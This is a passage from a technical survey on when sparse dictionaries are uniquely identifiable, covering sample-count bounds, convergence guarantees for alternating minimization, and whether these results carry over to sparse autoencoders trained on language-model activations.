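| Hillar and Sommer, codes in general position | k < spark(D)/2 | all | k·C(K, k)² | 940,800 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | k < spark(D)/2 | all | (k + 1)·C(K, k) | 2,240 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | atoms in any two supports of the family independent | K runs in a circle | K(k − 1)·C(K, k) + K | 17,936 |

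These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They are large because the proof must cover the worst case, in which the samples from one support are spread over all 560 supports of a rival dictionary, two to each. That accounts for 1,120 samples, so it takes 1,121 to guarantee that three of them share a rival support.

A rival dictionary would depend on many coincidences, which random coefficients rule out with probability one. Hillar and Sommer fix a dictionary and draw each nonzero coefficient independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Four samples per support are then enough to rule out a rival when k = 3. With probability one, any four samples that lie in a common three-dimensional subspace have the same true support. A rival support can therefore cover at most four samples, and can cover four only if they share a true support. There are 4 × 560 samples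 and 560 rival supports, so every rival support must cover exactly the four samples of one true support.

This version still needs samples from all 560 supports. If the supports are random too, Hillar and Sommer give (k + 1)·C(K, k)/β samples for a failure probability of β, which is 44,800 for β = 5%. Fewer are enough in this example if the supports are drawn uniformly, since about 9,000 samples give every support at least four with 95% probability. If some combinations of atoms are rare, covering them all takes more samples.

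In simulations with small families of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the samples needed for the guarantee. For square dictionaries, Cohen and Gillis proved that far fewer samples, on the order of K³/(K − k)², are enough if they are well spread over the hyperplanes spanned by K − 1 atoms. When the share of zeros in the codes is fixed, this number grows only in proportion to K.

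They also showed that some cases require many samples. For k = K − 1, they constructed K³ − 2K² samples that fit two different dictionaries, which is 32 samples for four atoms and 3,584 for 16. Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how many samples are necessary for overcomplete dictionaries. This question matters at the scale of language models, where C(4,096, 40) is about 3 × 10⁹⁶ and no dataset could contain as many samples as any of the counts in the table.

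### Noise, dependent atoms and the wrong dictionary size

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers approximate fits. Suppose a rival dictionary reproduces every clean sample Dz to within ε, using k-sparse codes. If ε is below a certain threshold, every rival atom is within C₁ε of the corresponding true atom after reordering and rescaling, so the error in the atoms grows at most linearly with the error in the fit. If the measured samples contain noise of size up to η and the rival fits them to within η, we can take ε = 2η.

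For k = 1, with one sample per atom, C₁ is one divided by the smallest coefficient. For example, if another dictionary reproduces the sample 2d₁ to within 0.1, it must have an atom that, after rescaling, is within 0.05 of d₁. For larger k, C₁ also depends on the angles between the subspaces, because a small error can greatly shift the intersection of two nearly parallel planes. C₁ also grows when the samples of one support lie close to a smaller subspace, such as when two coefficients are nearly proportional across those samples. Garfinkle and Hillar give an explicit formula for C₁, but it is generally infeasible to compute.

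The result also extends to a learner that minimises the total number of nonzero entries over the whole dataset, without limiting each code to k of them. Such a learner could use more than k atoms on some samples if it uses fewer on others, so the guarantee requires more data. For the 16 atoms in the circle, the sufficient number of samples rises from 17,936 to 202,256.

The weaker condition on the dictionary can hold even when sparse codes are not unique in general. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions, the coordinate vectors e₁, …, e₅ and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The vectors e₁, e₃, e₅ and v are dependent, so the spark is 4 and two-sparse codes are not unique. For example, e₁ + e₃ equals v − e₅. Suppose, however, that the atoms are arranged in a circle, with v between e₅ and e₁, and that only neighbouring pairs appear together. No two such pairs contain all of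 e₁, e₃, e₅ and v between them, so the theorem still applies and enough data determine all six atoms. The vector e₁ + e₃ can then be coded only as v − e₅, because e₁ and e₃ are not neighbours.

In practice we also don't know K. Suppose the learned dictionary has K′ atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that K′ cannot be smaller than K if the fit is good enough. If K′ is larger, but K′(r − 1) < Kr, the learned dictionary still contains at least

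K − (r − 1)(K′ − K)

of the true atoms, up to the same error.

The formula follows from counting memberships as before. There are Kr memberships, and no learned atom can have more than r. If all K′ learned atoms had at most r − 1, they would account for at most K′(r − 1) memberships. An atom with the full r adds only one to this limit, so at least Kr − K′(r − 1) atoms must have r memberships, and these match true atoms. This difference equals the expression above.

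For the 16 atoms in the circle, r = 3, so a dictionary with 17 atoms must contain at least 14 of the true ones, and one with 20 at least 8. At 24 atoms the guarantee disappears. In the 4 × 4 grid, where r = 2, a dictionary with 20 atoms must contain at least 12. The number of samples per support also has to grow, because C(K′, k) replaces C(K, k). The theorem doesn't identify which of the learned atoms are the true ones.

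### Results for a particular objective

The theorems so far apply to any method that finds sufficiently sparse codes with a small enough error. But a practical method minimises a particular objective, and the true dictionary may not be a minimum of it, as in the earlier example where L1 minimisation merges a pair of atoms. Other results therefore start from an objective or an algorithm and a random model of the codes, and they need far fewer samples.

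Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that exact recovery is possible for square dictionaries. If D is invertible, then Z = D⁻¹X, so every row of Z is a linear combination of the rows of X. With enough random sparse codes, the rows of Z are the sparsest such combinations, and their algorithm, ER-SpUD, searches for them. According to Cohen and Gillis, roughly K log K samples are enough when k is at most of order √K. The argument needs D to be invertible, so it doesn't extend to overcomplete dictionaries.

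The local result of Gribonval and Schnass for the L1 criterion also concerns square dictionaries. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and nonzero coefficients are Gaussian. Some samples can therefore have many active atoms, which the theorems above do not allow. Gribonval and Schnass prove that the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability once the number of samples exceeds a constant times K log K, provided the atoms are not too similar. With many samples, the requirement is that, for each atom, the square root of the sum of its squared cosine similarities with the other atoms is below about 1 − p. For example, if p = 0.2 and every pair among 16 atoms has the same cosine similarity, that similarity must be below about 0.21.

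A small change to the true dictionary changes all the codes. Coefficients that were zero can only add to the L1 norm. Nonzero coefficients can grow or shrink, and because their signs are random, these changes largely cancel. If there are enough zeros, the increase they cause exceeds any net decrease from the nonzero coefficients, so the L1 norm rises in every direction away from the true dictionary.

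*On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2014) covers overcomplete dictionaries and a different objective. K-SVD is a popular dictionary-learning algorithm that tries to minimise the squared reconstruction error with at most k nonzero entries per code. If the true codes are exactly k-sparse, the true dictionary has zero error and is therefore a minimum. Schnass asks what happens when the codes also have smaller entries beyond those k. The analysis assumes that the dictionary is a tight frame, meaning that the squared inner products of a unit vector with all the atoms have the same sum for every unit vector, and that all orderings and sign patterns of the coefficients are equally likely.

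In the limit of infinite data, the true dictionary is a local minimum if the coefficients fall off sharply enough after the k largest. For perpendicular atoms, the kth largest coefficient only has to exceed the next one by a fixed margin. Without a gap, the result fails. Suppose every sample is the sum or difference of two perpendicular atoms, but the learner may use only one atom per sample. Tilting one atom, d₂, slightly towards another, d₁, improves the fit to samples in which the two appear with the same sign. It doesn't worsen the fit to any other sample, because those that contain d₂ can be fitted equally well with their other atom. When k is set too low, the wrong atoms can therefore fit better than the true ones, even with unlimited data.

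Schnass shows that, with high probability, a local minimum lies within a distance of order K·N^(−1/4) of the true dictionary, where N is the number of samples and N/log N must be of order K³d. At this rate, halving the guaranteed distance takes 16 times as many samples.

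## Can alternating minimization find the right dictionary?

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, we still have to find it. Finding the best dictionary and codes together is NP-hard in general, but either is easier to find when we know the other. We can compute each sample's code separately if we know the dictionary, and we can find the dictionary by least squares if we know the codes. Alternating minimization starts from a guessed dictionary and alternates between these two steps. K-SVD and most other classical dictionary-learning algorithms work this way.

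### One iteration

Let D̂ be the current guess, with atoms of length one. In the version that Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analyse, an iteration has four steps:

1. For each data vector x, find the code ẑ with the smallest L1 norm that satisfies ‖x − D̂ẑ‖ ≤ ε.
2. Set every coefficient of size 9kε or less to zero.
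3. Put the codes side by side as the columns of Ẑ, and replace D̂ by the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖X − D̂Ẑ‖². The solution is XẐᵀ(ẐẐᵀ)⁻¹.
4. Rescale every atom to length one.

The tolerance ε tracks the error in the atoms and shrinks from one iteration to the next. Step 2 removes small coefficients that appear only because D̂ is slightly wrong. Thresholding finds the codes with less computation, by taking the inner product of x with every atom and keeping only the large inner products.

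This procedure can get stuck even when the data determine the dictionary. Take the samples x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0) and x₃ = (0, 0, 1), with three atoms and k = 1. Apart from order and sign, the only dictionary that fits exactly consists of the three samples themselves. Suppose the current guess contains x₁ twice, along with a = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The best code for x₂ uses a with coefficient 1/√2, and so does the best code for x₃. The least-squares update of a is then

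(x₂/√2 + x₃/√2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = a,

so a doesn't move. One copy of x₁ represents x₁ perfectly, and no sample needs the other copy. The squared error stays at 1, although the true dictionary has an error of zero.

If both halves of the iteration are exact, the squared error never rises, because one half finds the best codes for the current atoms and the other finds the best atoms for the current codes. *CoSpaDi* (2025), which uses dictionary learning to compress language models, proves this and notes that the result concerns only the value of the error. The error can converge while the dictionary is still wrong, as in the example.

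*On the Local Correctness of ℓ^1-minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng, Wang and Wright, 2011) extended Gribonval and Schnass's local result to incoherent overcomplete dictionaries. Like the original, the extended result doesn't establish which starting points are good enough.

### The first guaranteed basin of attraction

The basin of attraction of a solution is the set of starting points from which an algorithm converges to it. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the true dictionary has a basin of a certain size. They assume that X = DZ exactly, and that:

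- D satisfies the RIP with δ₂ₖ < 0.1, and its largest singular value is at most a constant times √(K/d);
- each code has exactly k nonzero coefficients, and all supports of that size are equally likely;
- the nonzero coefficients are independent draws from one bounded distribution with mean square 1;
- k is below a constant times d^(1/6);
- the number of samples is at least of order K² log K;
- each atom of the starting dictionary is within 1/(2592k²) of the matching true atom, up to sign.

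With high probability, each iteration then at least halves the bound on the error in the atoms, so ten iterations reduce it at least a thousandfold. This is called linear convergence. Enough iterations make the error as small as desired, and the algorithm can reuse the same samples throughout.

The k² in the starting condition comes from two factors of k. A sample combines k atoms, so if each guessed atom is off by ε, the total error in the sample can be proportional to kε. The proof bounds the error in each coefficient by 9kε. The least-squares step then combines the errors of all the coefficients, which in the worst case all shift an atom in the same wrong direction. To keep the true atom dominant, the proof requires each coefficient error to be below 1/(288k). It therefore needs 9kε < 1/(288k), or ε < 1/(2592k²).

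The limit on k arises because the proof bounds the new error by roughly 25,000k³/√d times the old one, so k³ must be small compared with √d for the error to shrink. If we took that constant literally, d would have to exceed 2.5 billion even for k = 1.

In practice the algorithm can start much further from the true dictionary than the guarantee allows. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with d = 100, K = 200 and k = 3. They measured the error as the sine of the angle between a true atom and its estimate, for the worst atom. The starting dictionary had an error of about 0.56, more than 10,000 times the radius of 0.00004 within which convergence is guaranteed. A few iterations reduced the error to 10⁻⁶.

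That starting dictionary came not from a random draw but from an earlier algorithm that looks for samples that share an atom. When the atoms are incoherent, with cosine similarities of order 1/√d, two samples that share an atom usually have a larger inner product than two that don't. The algorithm can therefore group samples that share an atom and estimate the atom from the direction in which the group varies most. Agarwal and colleagues show that these estimates are inside the basin, but only if k is at most of order d^(1/9) and at most of order K^(1/8), and no nonzero coefficient is too close to zero. Ignoring constants, the first bound limits k to about 2 when d is 768.

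### Getting the signs right is enough

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved convergence from starting atoms much further away, within order 1/log d of the true ones. They also assume that the largest singular value of the difference between the starting and true dictionaries is not too large. Their algorithm finds the codes by thresholding, keeping the inner products of size at least C/2 when every nonzero coefficient has size at least C.

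To see why this works, write the inner product of x with a guessed atom d̂ᵢ as

⟨d̂ᵢ, x⟩ = ⟨d̂ᵢ, dᵢ⟩zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨d̂ᵢ, dⱼ⟩zⱼ.

If d̂ᵢ is close to dᵢ, the first term is close to zᵢ. The sum is interference from the other active atoms. The model assumes the coefficients are independent with mean zero, so the terms of the sum largely cancel, and with high probability the total stays below C/4. The threshold then keeps exactly the right atoms, with the right signs, though the coefficients can still be somewhat wrong. Agarwal and colleagues bound the coefficient errors without using any cancellation, which is one reason their basin is so much smaller.

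When the signs are right, the algorithm can improve the atoms. It moves each d̂ᵢ in the direction of the average of (x − D̂ẑ)·sign(ẑᵢ), which points roughly from the guessed atom towards the true one. Arora and colleagues describe this as descending an unknown convex function, the squared error computed with the true codes. In the simplest version, the error shrinks geometrically until it is of order √(k/d). A modified version removes almost all of the remaining error.

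The theorem requires k to be below roughly √d/log d when the atoms have cosine similarities of order 1/√d. If all k interference terms had the same sign, they could add up to about k/√d, which is no longer small once k approaches √d. The coherence guarantee for unique codes stops holding at about the same point. The limit also appears to matter in practice, since Arora and colleagues remark that alternating minimization does not seem to work much beyond it.

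They also give an algorithm for finding a good enough starting dictionary. It picks two samples, u and v, and weights every other sample y by ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩. If u and v share exactly one atom, samples that contain this atom tend to get large weights of the same sign, and the contributions of other samples mostly average out. The leading singular vector of the weighted sum of yyᵀ is then close to the shared atom. The algorithm tries many pairs, discards those that don't give one clearly dominant direction, and stops when it has K different atoms.

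Few people use such a procedure. Most start from random atoms or randomly chosen samples. Arora and colleagues write that these starts "often work but we do not know how to analyse them", and in their conclusion they list this success among the "mysterious properties" of alternating minimization. They began the project because the simple heuristics were faster than the algorithms with guarantees, needed fewer samples and found better solutions.

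Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, removed the logarithm from the sparsity limit, so k can be of order √d. Ordinary L1 minimization is unstable when the dictionary estimate contains errors, so they use a variant that allows for those errors. The largest error in any single entry of the dictionary must start below a constant times 1/k, and it then shrinks by at least an eighth per iteration.

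The conference version of Chatterji and Bartlett's paper claimed convergence from a random start. Shivam Garg found an error in that claim, and the corrected version assumes a good start. Chatterji and Bartlett note that every analysis of this kind, including theirs, relies on the algorithm getting all the signs right at every iteration. Whether an algorithm must do so to converge is an open question.

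### Atoms that appear at different rates

The theorems so far assume that all atoms are about equally common. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, each atom has its own probability of being active, and atoms appear almost independently except that each code has exactly k active atoms. The signs of the coefficients are random. The paper analyses thresholding combined with either the least-squares update above or the single gradient step of the popular online dictionary learning method.

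They prove convergence from two kinds of start. One is a dictionary within order 1/log K of the true one, both atom by atom and in a weighted measure of the overall difference. The other can be much further away, almost at the maximum distance of √2, but it must meet extra conditions. The guessed atoms must be incoherent and reasonably spread out, and their cross-coherence with the true atoms must be diagonally dominant. This means that, after reordering, we have

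min_i |⟨d̂ᵢ, dᵢ⟩| ≥ c · log K · max_{i≠j} |⟨d̂ᵢ, dⱼ⟩|

for some constant c. Each guessed atom must therefore point much more clearly to its own true atom than to any other, and no two can point to the same one.

From either start, each iteration reduces the error by at least a quarter until it reaches the target accuracy. If the atoms are equally common and the dictionary is well spread, k can be as large as order d/log K, far above √d, because random supports rarely contain atoms that are hard to tell apart. The few that do still cause some errors, so the theorem guarantees only limited accuracy, even without noise.

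Learning takes more samples when some atoms are rare. The guarantee requires a number of samples per iteration that grows as 1/π³, where π is the frequency of the rarest atom, so halving this frequency multiplies the requirement by eight. Ruetz and Schnass expect that growth of 1/π^(3/2) would be enough. Their model does not include atoms that tend to appear together, which they leave to future work.

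### How far away a random start is

The table gives the conditions for the earlier example of SAEs with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 40. It ignores all constants and uses natural logarithms.

| Theorem | Limit on k | Limit for this example | Distance of the start | Distance for this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | d^(1/6) | 3 | 1/k² | 0.0006 |
| Arora and colleagues | √d/log d | 4 | 1/log d | 0.15 |
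| Chatterji and Bartlett | √d | 28 | 1/k in every entry | 0.025 |
| Ruetz and Schnass | d/log K | 92 | 1/log K, or diagonal dominance | 0.12 |

Only Ruetz and Schnass's limit allows k = 40, so the theorem that gives the radius of 0.0006 wouldn't apply here anyway.

Now suppose we start from 4,096 random atoms of length one. The cosine similarity between a random atom and a given true atom is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. The closest of the 4,096 has a similarity of about 0.13, so its distance from the true atom is √(2 − 2 × 0.13) ≈ 1.3. Two perpendicular atoms are about 1.41 apart, so even the closest random atom is only slightly closer than a perpendicular one. The probability that a single random atom lies within 0.12 of a given true atom is less than 10⁻⁷⁰⁰.

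A random start is too far from the true dictionary even though each reordering and choice of signs has its own basin, because the distance of 1.3 is already measured to the nearest guessed atom, with whichever sign fits better. A random start also fails the diagonal dominance condition. The condition requires the right match to beat every wrong one by a factor of order log K (about 8 here), but in a random start the best and second-best matches for a true atom are almost equally good. Ruetz and Schnass say that a random start is unlikely to meet their relaxed condition.

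We therefore can't use these theorems to predict whether two random seeds will lead to the same dictionary. If both runs started inside the basin, they would converge to the true dictionary, up to order and sign. But a random seed places the start far outside every guaranteed basin, where the theorems don't apply. The runs could still agree, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The actual basin can be much larger than the guaranteed one, as the experiment with d = 100 showed.

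### Where random starts lead

*Dictionary learning* (Schnass, 2018) reports that, on synthetic data, alternating algorithms with random starts usually recover 90–100% of the atoms, and it examines the ones they miss.

The main experiment used 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, with a coherence of only 0.18, k = 2 and a little noise. Schnass ran an alternating algorithm called ITKrM from ten random starts, with 20,000 new samples in each of 25 iterations. Four runs recovered 46 atoms and six recovered 44. The number of missing atoms was always even because, for every true atom that a run found twice, another learned atom was an equal mixture of two missing ones.

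The three-sample example above has the same pattern, and Schnass sketches a proof that such dictionaries are stable. Samples that contain the duplicated atom keep both copies in place. Samples that contain one of the two missing atoms pull the mixture towards it, but equally many pull it towards the other, so the mixture stays in the middle. Schnass concludes that we can't hope to prove that alternating minimization always finds an overcomplete dictionary. The algorithm can also fail from a starting dictionary that looks normal. Schnass constructed one with a coherence of 0.52 from which the algorithm missed 16 atoms.

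No run missed more than four of the 48 atoms, so any two runs shared at least 40 true atoms (83%). Such failures can make seeds disagree about some atoms, but in this experiment they were too few to produce runs that shared only 30% of their atoms.

In other experiments, the starting point mattered even less. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012) compared random starts with starts at the true dictionary, and both seemed to end with the same error. So random starts may work well on easy synthetic data, even though some fail.

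Algorithms can also try to repair the errors. Many implementations replace duplicate atoms with random ones, but few samples use a random atom, so it improves slowly. Schnass instead learned the replacements from the part of the data that the current dictionary fails to reconstruct. When two atoms have merged, this residual points mostly along their difference, which is the direction needed to separate them. With these replacements, the algorithm recovered every atom in the experiments on synthetic data.

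Some methods provably recover a whole square dictionary from random starts. Sun, Qu and Wright proved this for a descent method that can escape saddle points. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) gives a simpler method that learns one atom at a time when the atoms are perpendicular. With high probability, three refinement steps find the true atom closest to the random start. Each atom is equally likely to be the closest, so the method needs enough restarts to find them all. For K atoms, K(log K + t) restarts recover the full dictionary with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. For 768 atoms, about 7,400 restarts are enough for 95%.

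For overcomplete dictionaries, the guarantees for alternating minimization are still local, meaning that they require a starting point close to the true dictionary. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says the algorithms converge to the correct solution "at least locally". *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which uses alternating updates to find more consistent concepts, cites a recovery guarantee with the same requirement.

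### Learning more atoms than the true number

The convergence theorems also assume that we know K, but it may be better to learn more than K atoms. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, generated 300 samples from 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, with k = 3, and trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms. They measured recovery by the average squared distance from each true atom to the nearest learned one. Recovery improved as they added atoms beyond 70, until the dictionaries became so large that they overfitted the small sample. With more data, larger dictionaries did well.

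In a run with 100 learned atoms and 500 samples, each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or far from all of them. The samples used the correct atoms much more often, so Sulam and colleagues could keep the 70 most frequently used atoms and discard the rest. The resulting dictionary was closer to the true one than a dictionary trained with 70 atoms from the start. The usage of the least-used atom also dropped sharply once the dictionary had more than 70 atoms, which suggests a way to estimate K.

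A larger dictionary contains more initial guesses, so more true atoms have a guess nearby. This doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Sulam and colleagues retrained only the atoms that survived the selection, starting from their initial values, the results were worse. They suspect that the extra atoms also make the optimisation problem easier, but they haven't proved it.

The advantage shrinks as noise increases. *Hiding Data Helps* (2023) proves that when the data are noisy and the learned dictionary has too many atoms, minimising the usual objective can fail to recover the true atoms, however strong the signal is. Better optimisation wouldn't help in that case, because the dictionary that minimises the objective is itself wrong. The paper proposes hiding part of each data vector and judging the code by how well it predicts the hidden part. For a large class of data models, the true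 dictionary becomes optimal for this objective as the signal grows.

Extra atoms can also lower the measured agreement between seeds. The distance that Sulam and colleagues use ignores learned atoms that match no true atom, but a one-to-one comparison of two runs includes them. Two runs with 100 atoms each could both recover all 70 true atoms but differ in the other 30, so only 70% of their atoms would match.

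## Do the guarantees carry over to sparse autoencoders?

The classical theorems assume either exact k-sparse codes or an algorithm that solves for the codes again at every iteration. An SAE instead computes its codes in a single pass through an encoder, which gradient descent trains together with the dictionary, and its coefficients are usually nonnegative. Several groups have therefore proved theorems specifically for SAEs. Some of these theorems imply that training should lead to one dictionary, while others show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning any of the true features.

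### What one encoder pass can compute

Suppose x = Dz exactly and we want the encoder to return z. With the offset b set to zero, latent i computes its coefficient from row wᵢ of the encoder and an offset cᵢ. When the latent is active, the result is

⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + cᵢ = zᵢ⟨wᵢ, dᵢ⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ⟨wᵢ, dⱼ⟩ + cᵢ.

If the coefficients vary independently, this always equals zᵢ only when ⟨wᵢ, dᵢ⟩ = 1, cᵢ = 0, and ⟨wᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = 0 for every atom j that ever appears with atom i. If those atoms include 768 linearly independent ones, no encoder row can return zᵢ exactly in 768 dimensions, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. If every pair of atoms sometimes appears together, exact codes would require WD to be the K × K identity matrix, which has rank K. But WD has rank at most d, so exact codes are then impossible for any overcomplete dictionary.

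Approximate codes are easier to recover than exact ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reading features from a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. A single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,600 dimensions for 40 active features, roughly twice the 768 in Pythia-160M. Sparse optimization needs only a linear number, up to a logarithmic factor. A ReLU also helps, because it removes small interference when features are rare. When two sparse features share one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

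In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues measured how much error results from encoding in a single pass. They used noiseless data built from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Giving a modified SAE a five-step encoder reduced its mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001.

### The round-trip argument

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs meet the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. As they state it, the theorem needs k-sparse codes, exact reconstruction, enough data and a spark above 2k. TopK limits the codes by construction, and training reduces the reconstruction error. For the spark, they rely on what they call the round-trip property. If E is the encoder, then

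E(Dz) = z for every k-sparse code z.

In other words, if we decode a k-sparse code and encode the result, we get the same code back. This does imply a high spark, because if two k-sparse codes satisfy Dz = Dz′, then z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′, so every vector has at most one k-sparse code.

Training, however, applies the two maps in the opposite order, making DE(x) close to x for each input x in the data. To derive the round trip E(Dz) = z from this, Song and colleagues assume zero reconstruction error and "reachability", meaning that every k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training input. If z = E(x), zero error gives Dz = DE(x) = x, so E(Dz) = E(x) = z.

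The weak point is the reachability assumption, because there are infinitely many k-sparse codes and no finite dataset can reach them all. Without it, zero reconstruction error ensures only that the codes the encoder already produces are recovered when they are decoded and encoded again. For example, with the earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 and k = 2, an encoder that uses only the first two atoms reconstructs every nonnegative vector in the plane perfectly, even though the spark is too low to guarantee unique codes.

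More data can't remove the limit on a one-pass encoder, although Song and colleagues suggest that diverse training data can approximate reachability. The encoder in their proof takes the inner product of x with every atom and keeps the k largest in absolute value. If the input is a single atom dᵢ and k is at least 2, the round trip requires a code with only latent i active, so every other inner product with dᵢ must be zero. The same holds for every i, so all the atoms must be perpendicular to each other, which is impossible when there are more than d of them. The rank argument above also rules out the round trip for separately trained encoder rows. The round trip does imply high spark, but no overcomplete SAE with a one-pass encoder can achieve it for every k-sparse code.

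Their experiment doesn't depend on the proof. They drew 16 random atoms in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 samples, each from three atoms with Gaussian coefficients. They then trained SAEs with 16 latents, setting k to the correct value of 3 for TopK. After matching, the average absolute cosine similarity with the true atoms was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the standard SAE, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty. By a rough calculation, two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE did little better than chance. Across five seeds, agreement between runs followed the same trend as similarity to the true atoms and ended at a similar value.

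Sixteen random atoms in eight dimensions have a spark of 9, above 2k = 6, and by the earlier estimate about 9,000 samples are enough to determine such a dictionary. So the standard SAE must have failed because of its objective, encoder or training rather than the data.

Part of the difference may come from whether the SAE allows negative coefficients. Half of the Gaussian coefficients are negative, and an SAE that allows only nonnegative coefficients needs two opposite latents for each atom, or 32 in total. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof allows negative coefficients, and if the trained one did too, it had an advantage unrelated to TopK. In Nelson and colleagues' larger test, which also used signed coefficients, the average similarity between seeds was 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.94 for a version that allows negative coefficients.

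### Two theorems about agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues take up two separate questions: whether the codes agree when the dictionaries do, and when both agree.

Their negative theorem, mentioned earlier, says that a stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. The proof uses an explicit dictionary. For k = 2, we can take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), u = (2, 1)/√5 and v = (1, 2)/√5. Then

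(3, 3) = 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) = √5 u + √5 v,

and every other vector in the plane can also be written with either pair. An encoder can use one pair or the other without changing any reconstruction. For larger k, the construction adds k − 2 atoms that both encoders share and keeps all remaining atoms in the same k-dimensional subspace.

This dictionary is contrived, since real activation vectors don't all lie close to a 40-dimensional subspace. The alternative encoder also only has to be continuous, so a single-pass network may not be able to compute it. The theorem shows that codes can differ when dictionaries agree, but not how often this happens.

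The positive theorem compares two SAEs with codes of exactly k active latents, trained on the same bounded distribution. It makes these assumptions about both:

- **Low error.** Each SAE reconstructs every input to within ε.
- **A relaxed RIP.** Take the atoms that are active on either of any two inputs. For codes that use only these atoms, at most 2k of them, D preserves squared length to within a factor of 1 ± δ, with δ < 1.
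- **Rich supports.** For each atom, the data contain two supports that have only that atom in common.
- **Varied coefficients.** On each observed support, the coefficients fill out a region of positive k-dimensional volume, with probability density bounded away from zero there.

After reordering and sign changes, matched atoms then differ by at most

2(1 + 2/α)η, where η = 2√k ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

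Here ζ measures how varied the coefficients are. The codes also differ by an amount proportional to ε. If everything else stays fixed, both differences go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The proof is an approximate version of the earlier argument about intersecting subspaces. Matching a subspace of one SAE with a subspace of the other requires k varied samples that share a support within each SAE. The relaxed RIP keeps the subspaces far enough apart that a small error moves their intersection only slightly.

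While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. It guaranteed k varied samples on each support of one SAE, but the other SAE could have assigned those samples to different supports. The corrected assumption divides the region of coefficients among the other SAE's supports. There are at most C(K, k) such supports, so at least one covers a 1/C(K, k) share of the volume, and this share contains k varied samples. The Lean proof derives the bounds from a non-probabilistic version of this condition, and an ordinary written proof connects that version to the distribution of the data.

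The correction makes the permitted reconstruction error extremely small. For K = 4,096 atoms and k = 40, a share of 1/C(K, k) is about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷. With that share, the permitted error under the paper's formula for ζ is less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times the length of the largest input. The theorem therefore describes only the limit of perfect reconstruction and gives no useful bound for a trained SAE.

The relaxed RIP is weaker than the full one, but it still requires the absolute cosine similarity of any two atoms that are ever active to be at most δ, because every such pair occurs in the union of some two supports. This excludes a dictionary that contains both d and −d, even though nonnegative coefficients distinguish them. Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite atoms.

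We can test the condition on a sample of supports by computing the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in each union. They must all lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1, which takes little compute to estimate but can be small even when one eigenvalue is near zero. For 80 atoms, the average would have to be below 1/80 to guarantee that δ is less than 1.

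### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true features exist and examines which solutions the reconstruction loss allows. It replaces the loss with a simpler one that includes only inputs with a single active feature. If vᵢ is the direction of true feature i, the simplified loss is a weighted sum of the errors ‖vᵢ − D·E(vᵢ)‖².

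Suppose we fix which features activate which latents in the simplified loss. Each latent's output is then either zero or a linear function of its encoder row, so the reconstruction is linear in the encoder weights or the decoder weights when the other set is fixed. The squared error is therefore convex in each set separately. As in alternating minimization, optimizing either set alone is easy, but the joint problem can still have poor solutions.

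The loss is zero whenever D·E(vᵢ) = vᵢ for every feature. If there are more latents than features, many SAEs satisfy these equations. Let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and use three latents with atoms

a = (1, 1)/√2, b = (1, −1)/√2, c = (−1, 1)/√2.

If an SAE's encoder rows equal its atoms, with a ReLU and no offsets, the input (1, 0) activates a and b, each with coefficient 1/√2. The SAE reconstructs this input perfectly, since a/√2 + b/√2 = (1, 0). It also reconstructs (0, 1) perfectly, using a and c. The loss is zero, yet every atom is at least 45 degrees from both true features. The SAE also reconstructs inputs in which both features are active. Tang and colleagues show a similar case with four features.

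Gradient descent can also stop at a solution that isn't optimal. In Tang and colleagues' two-feature example, the features are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the largest latent stays active. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (1/2, 1/2), and all of latent 2's weights are zero. Latent 1 has the value 1 on both inputs, so the SAE reconstructs both as (1/2, 1/2). Each reconstruction has a squared error of 1/2, so the total loss is 1.

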